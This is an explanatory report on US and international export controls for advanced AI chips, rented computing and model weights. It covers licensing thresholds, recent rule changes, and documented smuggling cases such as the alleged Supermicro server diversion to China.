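# International control of advanced AI chips, cloud computing and model weights

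## What would be controlled, and what would count as control?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models depend on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized computer chips in large data centers. A few firms in a few countries make these chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful ones out of China through export controls, which are laws that require a government license to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the chip controls, gives mainly military reasons for them. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it argues that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The same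 worry extends to computing power that foreigners rent and to the files that hold trained models.

### Chips, rented computing and weights

AI chips are physical objects that can be counted, and each can be in only one place at a time. Nvidia's widely used H100 sold for about $34,000 at its release in 2022. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. A shipment between two countries normally leaves a record in both, and the records can be compared. Juniewicz compared such records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports.

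Rented computing is a service. The customer uploads data and code over the internet and pays for time on chips that stay where they are, so nothing passes through customs. But the provider can cut off access at any time, which the seller of a chip cannot do after shipping it. Renting is also the usual arrangement at the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so a list of owners is a poor guide to who is training what.

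Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored as a file. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original intact, and the copy works exactly as well, so a thief needs to succeed only once and nobody can recall the copy. Whoever holds the file still needs chips to run the model, but a few servers can run a single copy of a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train.

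Chips, cloud computing and model weights can partly substitute for one another. A laboratory that cannot buy chips may rent access to them, and one that can do neither may run somebody else's weights on whatever hardware it has. Tightening control of one therefore shifts demand to the other two.

### From design to data center

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. A much shorter breakdown is enough to show where governments can intervene.

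Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most AI chips. By the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all units sold and, by Epoch AI's estimate, over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Four of the five companies are American, which gives the US government leverage over their sales wherever the chips are made.

Most chip designers don't own factories. The factories that make their chips rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. This is the narrowest point in the supply chain, and the Dutch government can block exports of the machines knowing that no other country can supply a substitute.

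Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, though it is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Epoch AI puts TSMC at about 90% of fabrication with the most advanced processes. TSMC's share of all chips made to other firms' designs, which include many older and simpler chips, is lower, at 72.5%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). In that wider market Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). SMIC's revenue grew 20% in a single quarter, but its rank in the wider market is a poor guide to how many advanced AI chips it can make.

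The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung took 50% and 33% of HBM revenue, and the American firm Micron took 18% (EconoTimes, *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, 2026; shares total 101% because of rounding). Samsung may have moved ahead in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against SK hynix's $7.6 billion, according to an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein (Kwon, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). The order hardly matters for export control, since both leaders are South Korean and any serious limit on memory needs South Korea's agreement.

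TSMC then joins processor and memory in a single package, using a process called CoWoS. Controls on memory and packaging would target AI more precisely than controls on processors. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025 but, Epoch AI estimates, only about 12% of advanced processor production. A general restriction on advanced wafers would therefore mostly affect phones and other products, while a restriction on HBM would fall almost entirely on AI. Restricting HBM would also affect Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

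Next, manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards, add networking and cooling, and build servers. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, in plants spread over several countries. Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China in US* (2026) reports that AI hardware lifted Taiwan past mainland China as a supplier of goods to the United States. Control gets harder once the servers are finished, because they can go to any distributor or cloud company that can pay for them. Until then, a regulator has a few very large companies to deal with.

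Most AI servers end up in the United States. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the American share at roughly 75%. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

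Foreign companies often run data centers outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States and finds that US companies operated 18% of them, or 48% when weighted by investment. Chinese companies operated 8%, or 5% by value. These figures are rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Whatever the exact shares, a state can claim authority over data centers on its territory and over those its companies operate elsewhere. Operators could then keep records of who uses the chips, check what AI companies say about their computing, and cut off those who break the rules.

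A government may have a legal claim over an activity because the company is headquartered in its country or because the activity takes place there, but neither connection is enough by itself to give it control. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions that Liu and Turobov map, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through foreign-owned plants and other operations on its territory. If the home and host governments disagree, the outcome depends on which one the company has more reason to fear.

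### Putting a number on computing power

A rule that restricts "powerful" chips needs a number. The US measure is total processing performance (TPP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers conventionally count each step as two operations. In practice, one can multiply the operations per second on the manufacturer's datasheet by the bit length, the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied.

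An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. That is more than three times the main threshold in the 2023 rule, 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Using 8-bit arithmetic would barely change the result, because halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. If the results differ, the highest one counts. Many chips can also run faster by skipping zeros in the data, and datasheets often list this higher speed, but it doesn't count toward TPP.

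A designer could try to get under the threshold by making smaller chips and selling more of them, so the 2023 rule also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 fell under the strictest category if its density was 5.92 or more.

TPP can be added up across a shipment, a company or a country. Applicants for a license to export AI chips must state the total TPP and attach a purchase order, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US government never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026, gave countries allocations in TPP, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). An exemption for small orders, described in the bureau's *License Exception Low Processing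 Performance (LPP)*, let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

Researchers more often use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power, because it lets them compare different chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which helps Google produce its AI chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them. Epoch AI counts these as 2 million H100e, or about 2.5 per chip.

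Both units leave out a good deal. TPP measures arithmetic, not how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, which often limits how fast a finished model can answer users. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. TPP will probably need to be replaced, as an earlier US government measure of computer performance was. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the earlier measure could no longer properly distinguish cheap mass-market systems from the specialized machines that mattered for security.

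### Licenses, reexports and end-use checks

If an American firm sells servers containing H100s to a company in Malaysia, the sale is an export. Whether it needs a license depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If a license is required, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS usually states in its rules whether it leans toward approval or refusal. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant has to show why BIS should make an exception. In 2023 BIS applied that policy to the D:5 countries, which are under a US arms embargo and include China.

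If the Malaysian company later ships the servers to Singapore, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. The United States claims jurisdiction over reexports too, even when no American takes part. A sale to another firm inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer, which the regulations cover separately. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, so a chip made in Taiwan can need a US license even if it never enters the United States.

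Diversion means sending a lawfully exported item on to a forbidden destination or user. The traditional way to detect it is an end-use check, in which inspectors visit to see whether the item is in the licensed location and is being used as licensed. This works for a rack of servers. For a rented cloud account, the nearest equivalent is the provider's records, and for copied model weights, inspectors may have nothing to visit.

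### What a global regime could be, and what it could be for

People who call for a global regime can mean different things. One is a single country's law with worldwide reach, which is roughly what the United States has built. It needs no negotiation, and it lasts as long as foreign companies depend on American designs, tools or customers and prefer complying to finding substitutes.

Another form of control is a club of suppliers. The classic example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states set up after India's 1974 nuclear test. A club for AI chips would need at least the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Several US allies already restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. A club can close gaps that one country's law leaves open, but its rules can be only as strict as its least willing member will accept. It also gives an excluded country a strong reason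 to build its own industry.

A different approach would be a treaty that includes rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, and the treaty subjects its non-nuclear members to inspections. A comparable agreement on AI could cover the chips China makes for itself, which suppliers cannot control by refusing to sell. But its members would have to accept limits, or at least inspectors, on their own territory.

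Whether a control succeeds depends on which of three goals it serves. Denial means that the target gets none of the controlled item. Delay means that the target gets less of it, or gets it later, while others move ahead. The third goal is to know who has what, so that governments can anticipate a large build-up or check whether a promise is being kept. Official language tends to combine the first two goals. In the 2023 rule, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote of "preventing or limiting" weapons development.

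The same evidence can lead to different judgments of chip controls, depending on their goal. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is a failure if the goal is to deny China the chips, but it might still be a success if the goal is delay and China would otherwise have bought far more. If the goal is to know where the chips are, the width of the range matters most, since the top is more than five times the bottom. Federal Reserve staff (2026) likewise treat their figures for Chinese computing capacity as a lower bound because the country's infrastructure is opaque.

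The goals can also conflict. A ban gives buyers a reason to hide, so stricter denial may leave governments knowing less. A register of chips works best when owners lose little by signing up. Which goal is realistic also depends on what is being controlled. Delay suits chips, because quantity matters and a few thousand chips outside the controls make little difference. Monitoring suits rented computing, because the provider is involved throughout. Control of model weights either succeeds or fails almost completely, because a single leaked copy can supply everyone who has the chips to run it.

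## How does chip licensing work, and what do the rules now allow?

To find out whether a shipment needs a US license, exporters check the chip's performance, destination, buyer and end use, in roughly that order. A chip below the performance thresholds usually doesn't need one. For any other chip, the destination, the buyer or the end use can by itself trigger the license requirement.

### From datasheet to license

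The exporter first compares the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density with two bands in the regulations. The upper band starts at the main TPP threshold of 4,800, or lower for very dense chips. The lower band starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Servers that contain such chips fall under the same controls.

Whether a shipment needs a license also depends on its destination. Exporters need one for China and the other D:5 countries, and for countries that the United States lists for national security or missile concerns, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Since November 2026, they have also needed one for five more countries with a high risk of diversion. Germany and Japan are on none of these lists, so shipments there normally need no license.

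Since November 17, 2023, sales of advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau have required a license, wherever the company operates, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in later guidance. Sales to the German subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore need a license, just as sales to its parent do. Without this rule, a Chinese company could avoid the license requirement by taking delivery abroad.

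Finally, exporters need a license if they know that the chips will be used for certain military or weapons purposes. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Since November 2026, the same rule has applied to chips for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

If any of these tests requires a license, the exporter first looks for a license exception, which is a standing permission for a defined type of shipment. If none fits, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments, including Defense, State and Energy. Under case-by-case review, BIS starts with no lean toward approval or refusal. This is much better for the applicant than a presumption of denial, but it does not guarantee approval.

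### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and many go straight into servers elsewhere in Asia. The United States claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule. The version for advanced chips has two parts, one about the product and one about its destination.

A foreign-made chip meets the product test if it exceeds the performance thresholds and was made either directly with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. TSMC's production lines depend on machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so nearly every advanced AI chip it makes meets the test, even if the chip contains no American parts. The older *de minimis* rule is much narrower, usually covering a foreign product only if controlled American content exceeds a set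 share of its value.

The destination test originally covered shipments to listed countries and companies. BIS extended it to the whole world in January 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the bureau kept that scope when it rewrote the rules in November 2026. Some shipments still don't need a license. For example, a chip sent from Taiwan to Germany is under US jurisdiction but can normally be shipped without one. The German buyer would need US permission to resell it to a company in China.

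The claim works because TSMC needs American machines, spare parts and software to keep its plants running. When the United States used an earlier version of the rule against Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

A manufacturer also has to know what it is making, because a Chinese designer might order an AI processor and describe it as something else. BIS therefore presumes that certain advanced chips belong in the upper band and are for data centers, unless the designer is on an approved or authorized list or the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut it when the designer or its parent is in a country to which AI chip exports require a license. As a result, TSMC and the companies that package its chips have to do much of the checking.

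### Thresholds and the chips designed around them

The first controls, in October 2022, applied only to chips that both reached 4,800 on the measure of arithmetic and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same arithmetic performance but slower connections. It later made a similar version of the H100, the H800.

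In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a performance density test, which brought both chips under the rules. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just under the lower band's limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The H20 can do less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic, so it is a poor chip for training large models. It is much better at running finished models, because memory speed often limits that work and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

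The Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales to China in April 2025. Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it told Nvidia that sales could resume. In December it said it would also allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that strict controls had given market share to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and that the United States would keep more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American chips (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

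### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had meanwhile tried to set rules for the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that exporting the most advanced models, or the means to produce them, carried some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer was a vetted company in an allied country. It also argued that other countries needed large numbers of chips to benefit from AI, and that American developers might need to build abroad. So it required a license for advanced chips everywhere, but eased the requirement depending on the destination and the buyer.

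The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 close partners, among them Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies could import chips for use there with few limits. The bottom tier was the D:5 countries and Macau, where BIS would deny license applications by default. All other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, were in the middle tier. Each had a basic allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

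Companies could get more chips by becoming validated end users, which required vetting by BIS and accepting security and reporting conditions. A company from a top-tier country could seek a single approval to build in most of the world, as long as it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for approval country by country, for up to about 320,000 H100s in each by the end of 2027. The small-buyer exception covered orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year, which did not count against the national allocation.

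This was the only US chip rule so far to place a worldwide limit on quantity, and the small-order exception was its weak point. Thirty buyers using the exception in full could have imported as many chips in one year as their country's basic allocation permitted in three. Smugglers could have exploited this by using many shell companies, although the exception excluded firms with Chinese parent companies.

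The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule for political reasons before anyone could test it. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. American AI companies and allied governments had objected that the rule could weaken competitiveness and hold back innovation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. Middle-tier governments had a grievance because the rule capped their access to technology that their neighbors could buy freely.

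The replacement took 18 months, and the old rule stayed in the regulations in the meantime. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General to decide whether the press release that shelved it was itself a rule, the law firm Pillsbury reports. A more practical problem was uncertainty about exports to Chinese companies abroad. The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for upper-band chips, the most powerful on the list, into its own worldwide license requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the test still applied. BIS received questions about this, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and confirmed a year later, in guidance of May 31, 2026, that it did.

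### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some sales to China and Macau. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, if they were already on sale in the United States. It names the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to fit the AMD chip, whose TPP is about 20,900.

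| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | US policy on sales to buyers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Banned in April 2025, allowed again three months later |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
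| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

To qualify, the exporter has to show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. It must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and list any customers in China or seven other places who will use the chips remotely. The buyer has to screen those customers. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims.

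The volume cap limits the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau to half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count starts with the first commercial US shipment, so an exporter can immediately count all of a chip's past American sales toward its allowance. Khawam estimates that the cap would let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly twice what its own factories were expected to produce in 2026. The 900,000 figure falls within Epoch AI's estimated range for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

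The cap is only a maximum, so deliveries may be lower. In March 2026 Khawam found that American licensing terms had delayed shipments, while Beijing was giving Chinese companies only conditional approval to buy.

The case-by-case policy also covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia, or if the chips would ship directly from Taiwan to Shanghai. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting the chips in China, where American inspectors have the least access, than in a third country.

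Routing the chips through the United States also gives the government a chance to tax them. The licensing rule doesn't mention a payment, but the Treasury collects a separate 25% tariff on covered chips that will eventually go to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and critics have questioned whether this tariff is legal.

I think critics of the safeguards have a stronger case about what happens after delivery. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who concluded that the certifications would be hard to verify because buyers can move chips once they are inside China. Many of the likely buyers also have documented links to the Chinese military. For example, the US Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, though the listing doesn't by itself stop Tencent from buying. The laboratory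 test is the easiest condition to check, but it shows only that the chip is an H200.

### The five-country requirement

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of what BIS calls an "unacceptable risk of diversion." The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. The rule is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS takes public comments until January 19, 2027.

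The requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter meets reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license. A Malaysian company needs one to use the same servers there, and so does a Japanese company, even though it could import them into Japan freely. The Diffusion Rule would have limited how much of its computing power an American cloud company could place in any one of these countries, but the new exclusion relies on reports instead.

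There is a security argument for the exclusion. American companies have assets and executives within reach of US courts, and would lose far more than a small reseller if regulators caught them diverting chips. But the exclusion also favors American cloud companies over their local competitors, which makes it harder to present the rule as purely a security measure.

Compared with the Diffusion Rule, the new approach leaves most countries alone and focuses on those where BIS sees a problem. This should cause less friction with allies, but it also shows smugglers which countries to avoid, so BIS will have to detect when smuggling moves to a country beyond the five listed.

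### The AI Overwatch Act

All of these policies came from the executive branch, which can change them without a vote in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would put part of the policy into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 2 in January 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced another in April.

The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides data center chips into two classes. "Covered" chips include those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as less powerful ones with fast memory or connections. BIS would have to send Congress the license application at least 30 days before approving a sale of these chips to a country of concern. BIS would also have to certify that it had enforceable ways to keep the buyer from supporting the country's military, intelligence or surveillance, which would be difficult to do for almost any large Chinese cloud company.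 "Restricted" chips are those with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with very high density, and BIS would have to refuse every license for them.

The House version would let Congress use the 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution. US arms sales have worked this way since the 1970s. Khawam writes that lawmakers have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales and none has ultimately stopped a sale, because the president can veto the resolution. Notice to Congress would probably matter more for the publicity and delay it causes than for the power to block sales.

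The Act is now part of the annual defense bill, which often carries other legislation because Congress passes it nearly every year. The Act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, describes this version as an 18-month extension of President Trump's ban on the most advanced chips (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). A House Republican released the bill's final text on December 8, 2026, and the House could vote within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former Biden official cited in the article, says the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for the next 18 months.

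As of December 9, 2026, the measure is not law, though its prospects look good. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports bipartisan support that grew after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of chips to China. But Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the previous year's defense bill.

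### Does a performance threshold hold?

A threshold for individual chips is easy to apply because anyone can check a datasheet. But designers can build a chip that falls just below it, and buyers can make up for weaker chips by connecting large numbers of them.

Nvidia has designed new chips to fit under the limits after each major set of chip controls. It made the A800 and H800 after the 2022 rule and the H20 after the 2023 rule, each time reducing the specifications that BIS measured while preserving as much of the chip's other capabilities as possible. Adding measurements helps, and the January 2026 rule covers memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic performance. But AI workloads change, and the best chip for next year's models may depend on a feature that no current rule covers.

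The Senate bill instead makes the limit depend on a chip's age. A chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 would be "restricted" at a TPP of 4,800, so Nvidia could not design a new product with a TPP of 20,900 and sell it to China. The H200 would keep its more lenient treatment because it is older. This seems to me a good way to stop companies from designing up to the higher limit, but it is less effective for chips below 4,800. A new chip like the H20, with modest processing power and very fast memory, would be "covered" but not "restricted," so BIS could still license it after notifying Congress. The bill also exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, which leaves room for argument about powerful gaming cards.

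The second weakness is harder to fix. Developers already train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips at once, so a limit on each chip doesn't limit the whole system. It would take about 23,000 H200s or 152,000 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of 10,000 B200s. Going by Nvidia's power ratings, the B200s would draw about 10 megawatts, the H200s 16 and the H20s 61, before counting cooling and networking. The larger clusters would also lose more time moving data between chips. These drawbacks might make training prohibitively expensive with H20s, but with H200s they would mainly add to the expense.

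A performance threshold does little to slow a buyer who can get hundreds of thousands of chips that are half as good as the best ones. If China bought all 900,000 H200s that the January rule might allow, it would gain as much raw computing power as it would from 400,000 B200s, even though BIS presumes it will deny licenses for the B200. A threshold can slow a buyer who can get only a few chips, or only much weaker ones.

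Regulators have been moving toward limits on quantity for this reason. The Diffusion Rule set national allocations, the January 2026 rule imposes its 50% cap, and the November rule on data centers applies above a total of 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s), however many chips supply it. These limits are much harder to evade by redesigning a chip, but enforcing them requires knowing how many chips a buyer has and where they are, which can't be learned from a datasheet.

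## How do restricted chips reach China through third countries?

Most restricted chips that reach China illegally are first sold to buyers in other countries, in sales that appear lawful. Until November 2026, a Thai or Malaysian company could order H100 servers without a US license if it had no Chinese parent and the seller had no reason to expect the servers to be shipped onward. The smuggling happens when someone then ships the servers to China without the required reexport license. By then the manufacturer has been paid, and the servers are in a country where American officials need the local government's help to inspect a warehouse.

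### Front companies, brokers and universities

The simplest disguise is a front company, which orders chips in its own name and declares that it will use them itself. The company can even be in the United States. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people living there, two of them American citizens. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, lists the alleged diversion of 400 Nvidia A100s in a case involving the company Janford Realtor. Other buyers plan from the start to send the chips through a third country. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, three men sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company for shipment through Thailand.

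A cloud company makes a better cover, because it has a real reason to order tens of thousands of chips. If it orders more than it installs, it can sell the surplus. An inspector who visits will find a working data center and will notice the missing chips only by counting the machines and comparing the total with the company's import records.

Brokers connect these buyers with customers in China. They can work fairly openly there, since Chinese law doesn't forbid selling chips that the United States has restricted. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One of these vendors described a single order for 2,000. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia's rules required Nvidia staff to inspect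 the installation, but Epoch AI still counts its 2,400 chips as diverted.

Some final buyers appear in public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public documents, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers obtained the chips through companies without the usual credentials, as part of multimillion-dollar contracts. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.

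C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight chips. The license requirement that BIS introduced for five countries in November 2026 does not cover shipments through India. The third pathway in the C4ADS report is opaque corporate ownership, and its example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

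The university purchases and the 50 shipments total about $15 million, less than 1% of the value of the servers in the largest criminal case. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it looked at only six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents. Its findings are more useful for showing who ends up with the chips than for measuring the trade, since prosecutors tracing chips from the United States often can't identify the final recipients.

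### The $2.5 billion server case

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds machines around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The three face conspiracy counts covering export control violations, smuggling and fraud against the US government. The account below is the prosecutors', from the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, and has not yet been tested at trial.

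Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, what to order from Supermicro. Workers in the United States assembled many of the servers, which then went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1. A logistics firm there repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders through Supermicro's internal approval, the defendants and Company-1 prepared false papers naming Company-1 as the end user.

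Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The buyers may have been hurrying to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, which most companies would have had to comply with from May 15.

Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and it put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data center space for everything it was buying.

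The defendants also allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of dummy servers for auditors to inspect. These were non-working replicas of the machines already in China. Supermicro's auditors inspected one of the warehouses in August 2025. When the Commerce Department made its own end-use check in December, the defendants showed it some of the same dummies. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker preparing for that check by using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, then moving them onto the replicas and their boxes.

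If the allegations are true, inspectors can learn very little from counting boxes and reading serial numbers. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed the replicas, as would chips that could report their own location. BIS eventually froze shipments to Company-1, and the freeze was still in force when prosecutors filed the charges, according to Quartz (2026). But by then Company-1 had bought the $2.5 billion worth of servers.

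Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cited unnamed sources who identified it as OBON of Bangkok, a key company in Thailand's national AI program. It also reported that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several end customers. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, and Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify the report. A company with an official role in its country's AI plans would be an unusually convincing front because it has an obvious reason to buy chips in bulk.

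### The link to Megaspeed

By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so could have been in storage or awaiting installation, but a cloud company that ordered more chips than it installed would also show such a gap.

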